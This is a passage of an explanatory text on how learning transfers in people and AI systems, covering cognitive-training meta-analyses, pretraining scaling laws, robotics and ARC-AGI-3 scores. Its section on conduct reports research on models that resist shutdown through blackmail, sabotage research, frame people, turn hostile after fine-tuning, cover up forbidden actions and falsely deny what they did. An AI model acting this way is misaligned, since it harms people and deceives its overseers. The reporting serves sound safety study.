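The second score has to come from similar people or models that did not have the earlier training. Otherwise a link between chess and mathematics might only mean that children who are good at mathematics are more likely to take up chess.

Another measure is how much practice time the earlier training saves. If a pianist learns the accordion in 200 hours and a beginner takes 400, knowing the piano saved 200 hours. This can reveal transfer that the first measure misses, since the pianist may sound as bad as the beginner on the first day.

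### What people carry over

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded in 1901 that practising one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. They were testing the belief, common among teachers at the time, that Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general. In their experiment, a few people practised judging the areas of rectangles and got better at it, but the improvement carried over only partly to other shapes and sizes. Steve Faloon's memory training fits this conclusion, since his gains with digits did not extend to letters.

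Shared elements don't help people who fail to notice them. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and only small groups could pass safely, so he split his army and sent one group down each road.

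Across their experiments, about 10% of students solved the puzzle without the story and about 30% after reading it. When the researchers hinted that the story might help, about 75% succeeded. So nearly half of the students could use the story but didn't think to do so without the hint. In later work, students who compared two such stories were more likely to use the idea without a hint.

### Chess, music and memory training

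If practice at one demanding activity improved the mind in general, chess lessons should raise scores on tests that have nothing to do with chess. In 2019 Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined ten meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many experiments on one kind of training. They expressed every result in the same units:

effect = (trained group's average gain − control group's average gain) ÷ standard deviation before training

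On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.2 would be 3 points.

| Training | Tested on | All studies | Active controls only | Also corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Other memory tasks (near) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory | Reasoning, language, speed (far) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music | Far | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Far | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
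| Action video games | Far | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

An active control group does some other demanding activity, so both groups have reason to expect an improvement. Most of the far transfer disappears in comparisons with active control groups, which suggests that much of it was a placebo effect. The last column also adjusts for journals' preference for positive results.

The corrections lean towards zero because Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was nearest to zero when a statistical test found no clear effect. But this rule doesn't affect the column for active controls, and the evidence on working memory is strong without it. Pooling 70 samples with active controls gave an effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, also found near-zero far transfer in 50 studies of one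 commercial memory programme.

The evidence on chess is much thinner. Only three studies had active controls, and the interval for their effect runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit remains possible. Small groups are a problem throughout this research. The typical study had about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group.

### Is schooling far transfer?

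A child who learns to read can then learn from a recipe, a contract or a physics textbook. This looks like very broad transfer, and experiments on chess and memory games could not have detected it. A later review, *Cognitive Training*, defines its subject as the use of cognitive tasks or demanding activities to raise general ability. Ordinary schooling differs from such training in that it lasts for years and also teaches knowledge.

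Schooling does raise test scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the datasets came from countries that had raised the school-leaving age, which gave some children an extra year of school for reasons unrelated to their ability. Each additional year of schooling added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. The middle of that range, 3 points, is larger than any corrected far-transfer effect in the table.

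But a higher IQ score need not mean better general ability. Sala and colleagues cite a study by Ritchie and others in support of Thorndike's theory. It found that education was linked to better performance on particular kinds of test question, not to the general ability behind them all. Schooling may therefore work through many near transfers. Reading, arithmetic and following instructions are part of so many adult tasks that thousands of hours of practice at them help almost everywhere.

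Another reply is that most experiments use the wrong measure. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz pointed out that researchers usually give people a new problem and no chance to learn about it. They thought it more useful to test whether earlier education helps people learn the new subject faster, as knowing the piano helps someone learn the accordion. Researchers can measure this effect much more precisely in machines.

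### Pretraining as data saved

A developer who wants a model to write computer programs can fine-tune a pretrained model on code instead of training one from random weights. Any benefit from pretraining is then transfer from an earlier task to programming.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this benefit in characters of code. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and pretrained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to predict Python equally well. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Its English pretraining helped as much as about 300 million more characters of Python would have, roughly 1,000 times the amount used for fine-tuning.

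When Python was scarce, one formula fitted models of widely different sizes:

data transferred = 19,000 × (characters of Python)^0.18 × (number of parameters)^0.38

For the example above, the formula gives about 470 times the Python, so 1,000 is only a rough guide. A model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. Ten times as much Python raises the amount transferred only 1.5-fold. The benefit of pretraining therefore becomes much smaller relative to the data the developer already has, and pretraining matters most when examples of the new task are scarce.

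Pretraining could even do harm when data was plentiful. The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this negative transfer "ossification" because the pretrained weights seemed to adapt less well. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it, and larger models may not have the problem.

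*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a limit to how much pretraining can help. In its formula, *p* is the amount of pretraining data and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data:

loss = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*

*E* is the part of the new material that no model could predict, and *A*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. As pretraining grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves *G*, the transfer gap. If *G* is large, adding general text to the pretraining can't make up for a lack of training on the new task.

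Comparing the thousandfold saving in Python with the 0.01 for memory training would be unfair, because pretraining gives a blank network nearly everything it knows, whereas the people who did memory exercises already had years of schooling. Pretraining is more like schooling, and a better match for memory exercises is narrow training of a model that already knows a lot.

### Does mathematics make a model better at other things?

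Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitation, from correct worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores out of 100.

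| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Science, programming and medicine | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues average planning together with science, programming and medicine, which makes imitation look better than it was. When planning is left out, the average gain in the other three subjects is less than one point for imitation and almost ten for reinforcement. The paper gives reinforcement an average score of 60.0 across all four subjects, but the individual scores average 51.0.

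The difference probably arose because imitation changed the model more than reinforcement did. Imitation trains a model to reproduce another model's wording token by token, including habits unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement favours whichever of the model's own solutions worked. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's token probabilities much less, and that the tokens that shifted prominently included words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So". After imitation, many irrelevant tokens shifted too. The damage to conversation looks like catastrophic forgetting, although some scores fell so low (2.3 on a test of spotting false statements) that part of the drop may have come from answers in the wrong form.

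On this evidence, reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred more widely than memory or chess training does in people. But the starting model had only been pretrained, so some of its gains may come from learning to answer questions at all. Hard science questions also have much in common with mathematics, and the largest of the three gains outside planning, from 42.6 to 57.7, was on a test of such questions. The gain was 2.6 points on the medical questions, which have less in common with mathematics.

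Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast between the two methods in a survey of more than 20 open models. In the survey, they measured transfer as the gain in other areas divided by the gain in mathematics, which inflates the scores of models that learned little mathematics. A second imitation model, trained on shorter solutions, improved by less than 5 points in mathematics but scored 741% for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 80% for the reinforcement model.

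### From one body to another, and from text to robots

Robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so a movement that works on one may not work on another. In 2023 Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained shared models on them. The smaller model succeeded about 50% more often than a laboratory's existing method when the laboratory had little data, but when the laboratory had plenty, it did no better than a model trained on that laboratory's data alone. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in models trained on code.

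A larger shared model, also trained on text and images from the web, could make one robot perform tasks that appeared only in another robot's recordings. It succeeded at these tasks about three times as often as its predecessor, which was not trained on the other robots' data. The two models were otherwise similar, so this is good evidence that skills transferred between robot bodies.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, find the success of general-purpose models more surprising, since nobody designed models like Claude to control robots. A language model can control a robot by writing a program for it, which partly explains this success. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes CaP-X, a benchmark of how well models write such programs. On some tasks, coding models with the right software around them beat systems trained to control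 movement directly. Much of the model's work is still programming, which it has practiced a great deal, so going from text to a robot arm is not as far a transfer as it seems to a person.

How much the model has to do depends on the commands available to it. If it can order a robot dog to walk forward, the dog's own software handles the balance. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, therefore tested different levels of command, from high-level instructions down to direct motor commands.

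Language models have improved quickly at robotics tasks. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to do a series of tasks with a robot dog. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do them alone and got stuck connecting to the dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, which finished everything the employees had managed, about 20 times faster than their quickest team. The employees were beginners, though, and Ilie and colleagues stress that language models are far from having solved robotics.

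In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic reported that the model was better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. The announcement's video shows robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models under the same conditions, as well as most systems built specifically for robots.

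This is impressive, and there is little reason to think a specialist system has a special advantage if it loses to a general model. It is less clear how far the skill transferred, because a model that never practised unscrewing a bottle cap may still have read many robot programs and descriptions of how to open bottles.

### From advice to conduct

Developers also rely on transfer to make models behave well, because they can't train them on every situation they will meet. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training such behaviour out of older Claude models.

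Researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

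Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude, with no tools and nothing at stake, gave advice. This training also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, using 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The advice-trained model did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the test had hardly improved results on that audit, so most of the benefit of that training was near transfer.

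The quality of the advice mattered more than the format. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The results support this, although rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few if any of those texts were about blackmail.

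*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that explanations can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers trained two identical models to prefer certain cheeses. Before that, they trained one on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion. In scenarios like the blackmail test, the method cut misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The researchers have not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

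Bad conduct can also transfer. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, for example that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

Anthropic's own researchers have since been less optimistic that good conduct carries over. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

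The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can carry over to three kinds of written dilemma in two older models, but they also found training that didn't carry over. Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a clear example of failure when they tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. But when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

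The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The failure with the knife may also have been one of perception, since the models often misunderstood their surroundings. Misperception can't explain the false denials, because the researchers counted those runs only when the model knew or suspected the truth.

People don't reliably act on their ethical knowledge either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall. The study did not train anyone, so it can't show how much a course in ethics would change a person's conduct.

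### How can anyone tell what is new to a model?

A language model's correct answer to the tumour puzzle would not be evidence of transfer, because the model was almost certainly trained on the puzzle and its solution, which appear in many textbooks. A psychologist can ask a student whether they have seen the puzzle before, but few people outside AI laboratories can search a leading model's training data, and a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

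Even careful experiments face this difficulty. Hernandez and colleagues had to consider whether their general text contained a little Python. Kutasov and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

Another solution is to keep a familiar task but change one of its rules. In the tumour puzzle, a researcher could specify that the strong ray doesn't damage healthy tissue. Someone who understood the original would simply use the strong ray, while someone who had memorized the answer might still split it into weaker rays.

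Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks on this principle in 2023. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 15 + 17 makes 33. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in ordinary base 10 and much worse in base 9. Across the tasks, models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the familiar ones. The researchers included simple checks of whether the models understood each change, so misreading the rules can't explain the whole drop.

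A lower score doesn't prove that a model was only reciting, because the altered task may be harder. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. The test is much more useful when people take it too. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", then repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. People's scores stayed high, while the models' scores fell sharply. Holyoak, who had studied the tumour puzzle four decades earlier, replied with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that the models did worse because they had trouble counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

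A milder test of transfer changes the names in a task but keeps its rules. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues took puzzles about stacking blocks and replaced words like "block" and "stack" with unrelated ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Earlier language models had solved fewer than 5% of the disguised puzzles.

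These results are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. Two newer results suggest that models now depend much less on familiar material. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. According to thezvi, it also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It can't have memorized solutions to open problems, although it may well have read about every technique it used.

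Human experts depend on familiar patterns too. Chess masters can look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and rebuild most of it from memory, but they do only slightly better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random.

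## How much experience does each need to learn something new?

A ten-year-old can learn a new card game in a few minutes, but only after ten years of learning to talk, count and take turns. A language model can also learn the game from a page of rules, after training on trillions of tokens. Both need to acquire general abilities before they can learn a new task this quickly. People need far less text than models do to acquire those abilities. Until 2026, people also seemed to need less practice at each new task, but the leading models have overtaken them on the most careful test of this.

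### The words a child hears

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017, from day-long recordings of American families, how many words children hear. Researchers commonly use their data to put the total at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The leading AI companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its open-weight Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

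27 trillion ÷ 84 million ≈ 320,000

27 trillion ÷ 24 million ≈ 1.1 million

Qwen3 therefore trained on between 320,000 and 1.1 million times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. A talkative family would need almost four million years to say that much to a child.

The ratio exaggerates the difference, because Qwen3 and the child did not learn the same things. Qwen3's text covered 119 languages and dialects, along with programming, law and medicine. The child learned one or two languages and the general knowledge of a 12-year-old. A fairer comparison would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test it only on language.

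### Training a model on a child's share

In the BabyLM challenge, a competition held every year since 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The larger limit is a little above the upper estimate of how many words a child encounters by age 12. Much of the text is transcribed speech, including speech to children. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks" to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

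In the first year, Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words, though those larger models are weak by today's standards. The result is still good evidence that a network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and that most of a commercial model's training text serves purposes other than teaching grammar.

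The winners, though, went through the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. In 2024, Michael Hu and colleagues found that entries using more computing power generally did better, so some of the saving in words required more computation. Many entrants also tried presenting simple text before harder text, roughly as parents do, but this mostly didn't help.

Grammar also seems easier to learn than basic knowledge about the world. The 2024 winner did only a little better than guessing on a test of such knowledge, including how objects and people behave. A four-year-old would know much of this before learning to read.

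### Evolution and the other senses

Children learn about the world by looking at it and handling it. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models at the time. Qwen3 was later trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the child has received about 15 times as much data as Qwen3, at LeCun's two bytes per token.

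This changes which side has had more data, but it probably overstates how much a child learns from sight, because one second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. Landauer estimated that people retain about two bits a second, which is tens of millions of times lower than LeCun's estimate of the rate at which data comes in. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so vision can't be what makes up for the trillions of words a child never receives, at least for language.

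Sight helps with learning what words refer to. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six months and two years, together with what people said nearby. The model could match a word such as "ball" to the correct picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But adding images has not helped much with the rest of language. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge's contest for models trained on both pictures and text, no entry beat the organizers' baseline models.

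A count of words also leaves out the information that evolution provides. The human genome has about three billion letters, which hold six billion bits at two bits each. That is less than 1/78,000 of the 470 trillion bits that a brain's synapses could represent. Genes therefore can't specify most synapses individually, but they can lay out the brain, set how it learns and give it some initial expectations. Babies only a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if this surprised them. Psychologists call such early expectations about objects, space and other beings "core knowledge".

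Nobody knows how to convert a few billion years of natural selection into a number of tokens. It is safer to compare how many words a child and a language model each learn from, because researchers can estimate both numbers. But this comparison can't show whether a child's brain is a better learner or simply starts with more built in by evolution.

### Games without instructions

A test of learning something new should use a task that is new to everybody. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games written for this purpose. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, designed the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nothing moves until the player acts,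 so quick reflexes don't help.

The games have no instructions and no stated goal. In one, a key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The designers allowed only core knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned so far. To stop programs winning by luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

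ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In 90-minute sessions, participants encountered each game once, with roughly the same information that models get. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

ARC Prize correctly describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but most attempts failed. According to the counts in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. ARC Prize made its private games harder than these.

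The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed it and takes the median number of actions as the human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

A model that matches the baseline scores 100% on a level. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 25%. If it takes ten times as many, it would score 1%, though ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the baseline to save money. A model can score up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

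The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so it represents a typical successful player and is a higher standard than the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best of ten players, an even higher standard. The switch to the median and a change to the cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

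### From under 1% to 100%

In the spring of 2026 the leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to find out why. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. In a different game it cleared the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. That level happened to be passable despite the mistake, which then ruined its second level.

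Other failures look like negative transfer. The models kept mistaking the new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A person might make the same guess but would probably drop it when no ball appeared.

Six months later, the same test was nearly solved. The table lists each official score with its harness because the harness greatly affects the score. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets long.

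| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not named by ARC Prize | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
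| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July figure for Opus 5. Faisal (2026) gives the November figures by harness in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the foundation's results for the year. An earlier figure for Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness was 79%.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

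Only the leading models can do this so far. ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name harnesses, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Grok 4.7 at 10%, both tested after Astra. Both models do well on the foundation's older puzzles, which show a few solved examples and require one answer, so playing an unfamiliar game seems to take more than the ability to solve these puzzles.

### Remembering one's own thoughts

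When OpenAI looked into Sol's poor score, it found that preserving the model's reasoning between moves matters a lot. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens if each of a screen's 4,096 squares takes one character.

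When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarized old history instead of dropping it, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the same weights, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra's results suggest that the history matters as well as the reasoning. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The 96.7% came from the run with reasoning effort set to "none", which should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain in that run probably came from a better record of the game.

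Which harness is fair depends on what one wants to compare. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers if testers report them, but not software custom-made for the benchmark.

The Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A player who forgot this after every move and had to rely on a few jotted lines would do much worse than 48%. But the adapter also gives the model a written record of the game, and the human testers had no notepad. In a third setup, a research harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own programs. It wrote a maze solver for one game and then a program to predict where the guards would walk. ARC Prize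 rightly treats those results as the work of a model with tools, which its human testers did not have.

### What counting actions leaves out

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games the models could solve.

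ARC Prize now sees a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has learned the rules plays about as efficiently as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent called SARBLOH, which cleared 143 of 183 public levels, typically with 0.77 times the baseline number of actions, and failed the other 40. Averages of this kind make an agent that fails the hard levels look more efficient than it is. Astra's figure is much stronger evidence, because Astra finished nearly every level.

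So people don't learn this kind of task from less experience than machines, if experience means moves in the new game, although in March the same games were about the best evidence that they did.

The size of Astra's lead is less certain. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions it took, and ARC Prize prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. Under those conditions, it is often quicker to press a key and see what happens than to think a move through. Astra could think for as long as it liked between moves without lowering its score. Models aren't told how the test scores them either, but people with a reason to save moves might well have narrowed the gap.

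Astra had been pretrained on a vast amount of text before it played the games, and it may have practised on similar ones. The foundation believes models did practise on puzzles similar to its older ones. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. There is no such evidence for Astra, and the official games are private. The human testers also had decades of experience, in many cases including video games, but they had read far less.

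People were also much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If people finish 42% of the games they try, as they did on the public set, each finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, which is about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize also estimates that a tester's brain uses 20 watts for an hour and a half. That much electricity would cost 0.6 cents a session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing this with Astra's $340 would be unfair, because OpenAI's price has to cover chips, staff and profit, and the foundation gives no figure for the electricity Astra used. The tester's fee is the better comparison for anyone choosing between a person and a model, though model prices can fall quickly.

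The foundation does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal that a player can reach. An accounts team can't rely on either condition. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

Astra also doesn't keep what it learns. If it played the painting game again next week without its notes, it would have to relearn which key turns the container. Most people who had finished the game would remember that.

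## How can copies of a model share what they learn through their weights?

A person who has finished the painting game can explain it to a friend, but the friend still has to learn to play. Copies of a model all have the same weights in the same places, so when training changes one copy's weights, a program can make the same change in all the others.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so that each agent gets what all of them learned. He bases much of his case for digital computation on this ability and gives it as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

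People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton calls computation that depends on the quirks of one machine or brain "mortal", since the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger person can acquire it only by imitating what an older one says and does, which he describes as slow and painful. Digital computers avoid this problem, but they need precisely made chips and far more energy.

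### Thirteen thousand years of speech

Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Faster languages tend to pack less information into each syllable, so the rate varies little. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each is a file of 16 trillion bits:

16 trillion bits ÷ 39 bits a second ≈ 410 billion seconds ≈ 13,000 years

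A 400-gigabit network link, a common kind in data centres, could carry the file in 40 seconds.

This calculation compares the capacity of two channels, but most of what the larger one carries may not be new information. If one copy trains on Maria's new phone number, the training may slightly change all trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the full update is 16 trillion bits long, but the phone number contains only 33 bits, and Maria could read it out in a few seconds. An update can't carry more information about the world than the data behind it, because computing can't add facts that the data didn't contain.

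The same limit applies to larger amounts of text. If a model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one. A copy that trains on a million tokens, which a person could read aloud in about 83 hours, therefore receives at most 17 million bits. That is about a millionth of the size of the update.

The 13,000-year figure fits copying a whole model better, since the file contains everything the model has learned. But if the weights hold 2 bits of facts each, as Allen-Zhu and Li measured under good conditions, saying those facts would take 1,600 years. Landauer estimated that people retain only about two bits a second, a twentieth of what speech carries. At that rate, a listener would need about 32,000 years to learn the same facts.

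Sharing weight updates mainly saves work, because each copy trains only on its own part of the data and also benefits from the others' training. The copy that read a million tokens could send the others the text instead, which would be much smaller than the update, but every other copy would then have to train on it. Similarly, if thirty pupils divide a book into thirty parts, each still has to study what the other 29 report.

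### Averaging at every step

Ordinary training already works this way. The training program loads the same weights onto many groups of chips and gives each group a different portion of the next batch of text. Each group computes the gradient for its own portion. The groups then average their gradients, and all of them take the same step:

shared gradient = sum of the groups' gradients ÷ number of groups

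If the portions are equal in size, the loss on the whole batch is the average of the losses on the portions. The shared gradient is therefore the same, apart from rounding, as the one a single machine would compute from the whole batch. The copies have identical weights after each step.

Hinton is right that this sharing makes it possible to train on so much text. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need more than 200,000 years to finish the 27 trillion words used to train Qwen3.

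But at each step, the groups have to exchange as many numbers as the model has weights, and all of them have to wait for the slowest. A single broken chip can stop the whole run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 27% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% when it could drop the broken part and continue with the rest.

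### Averaging less often

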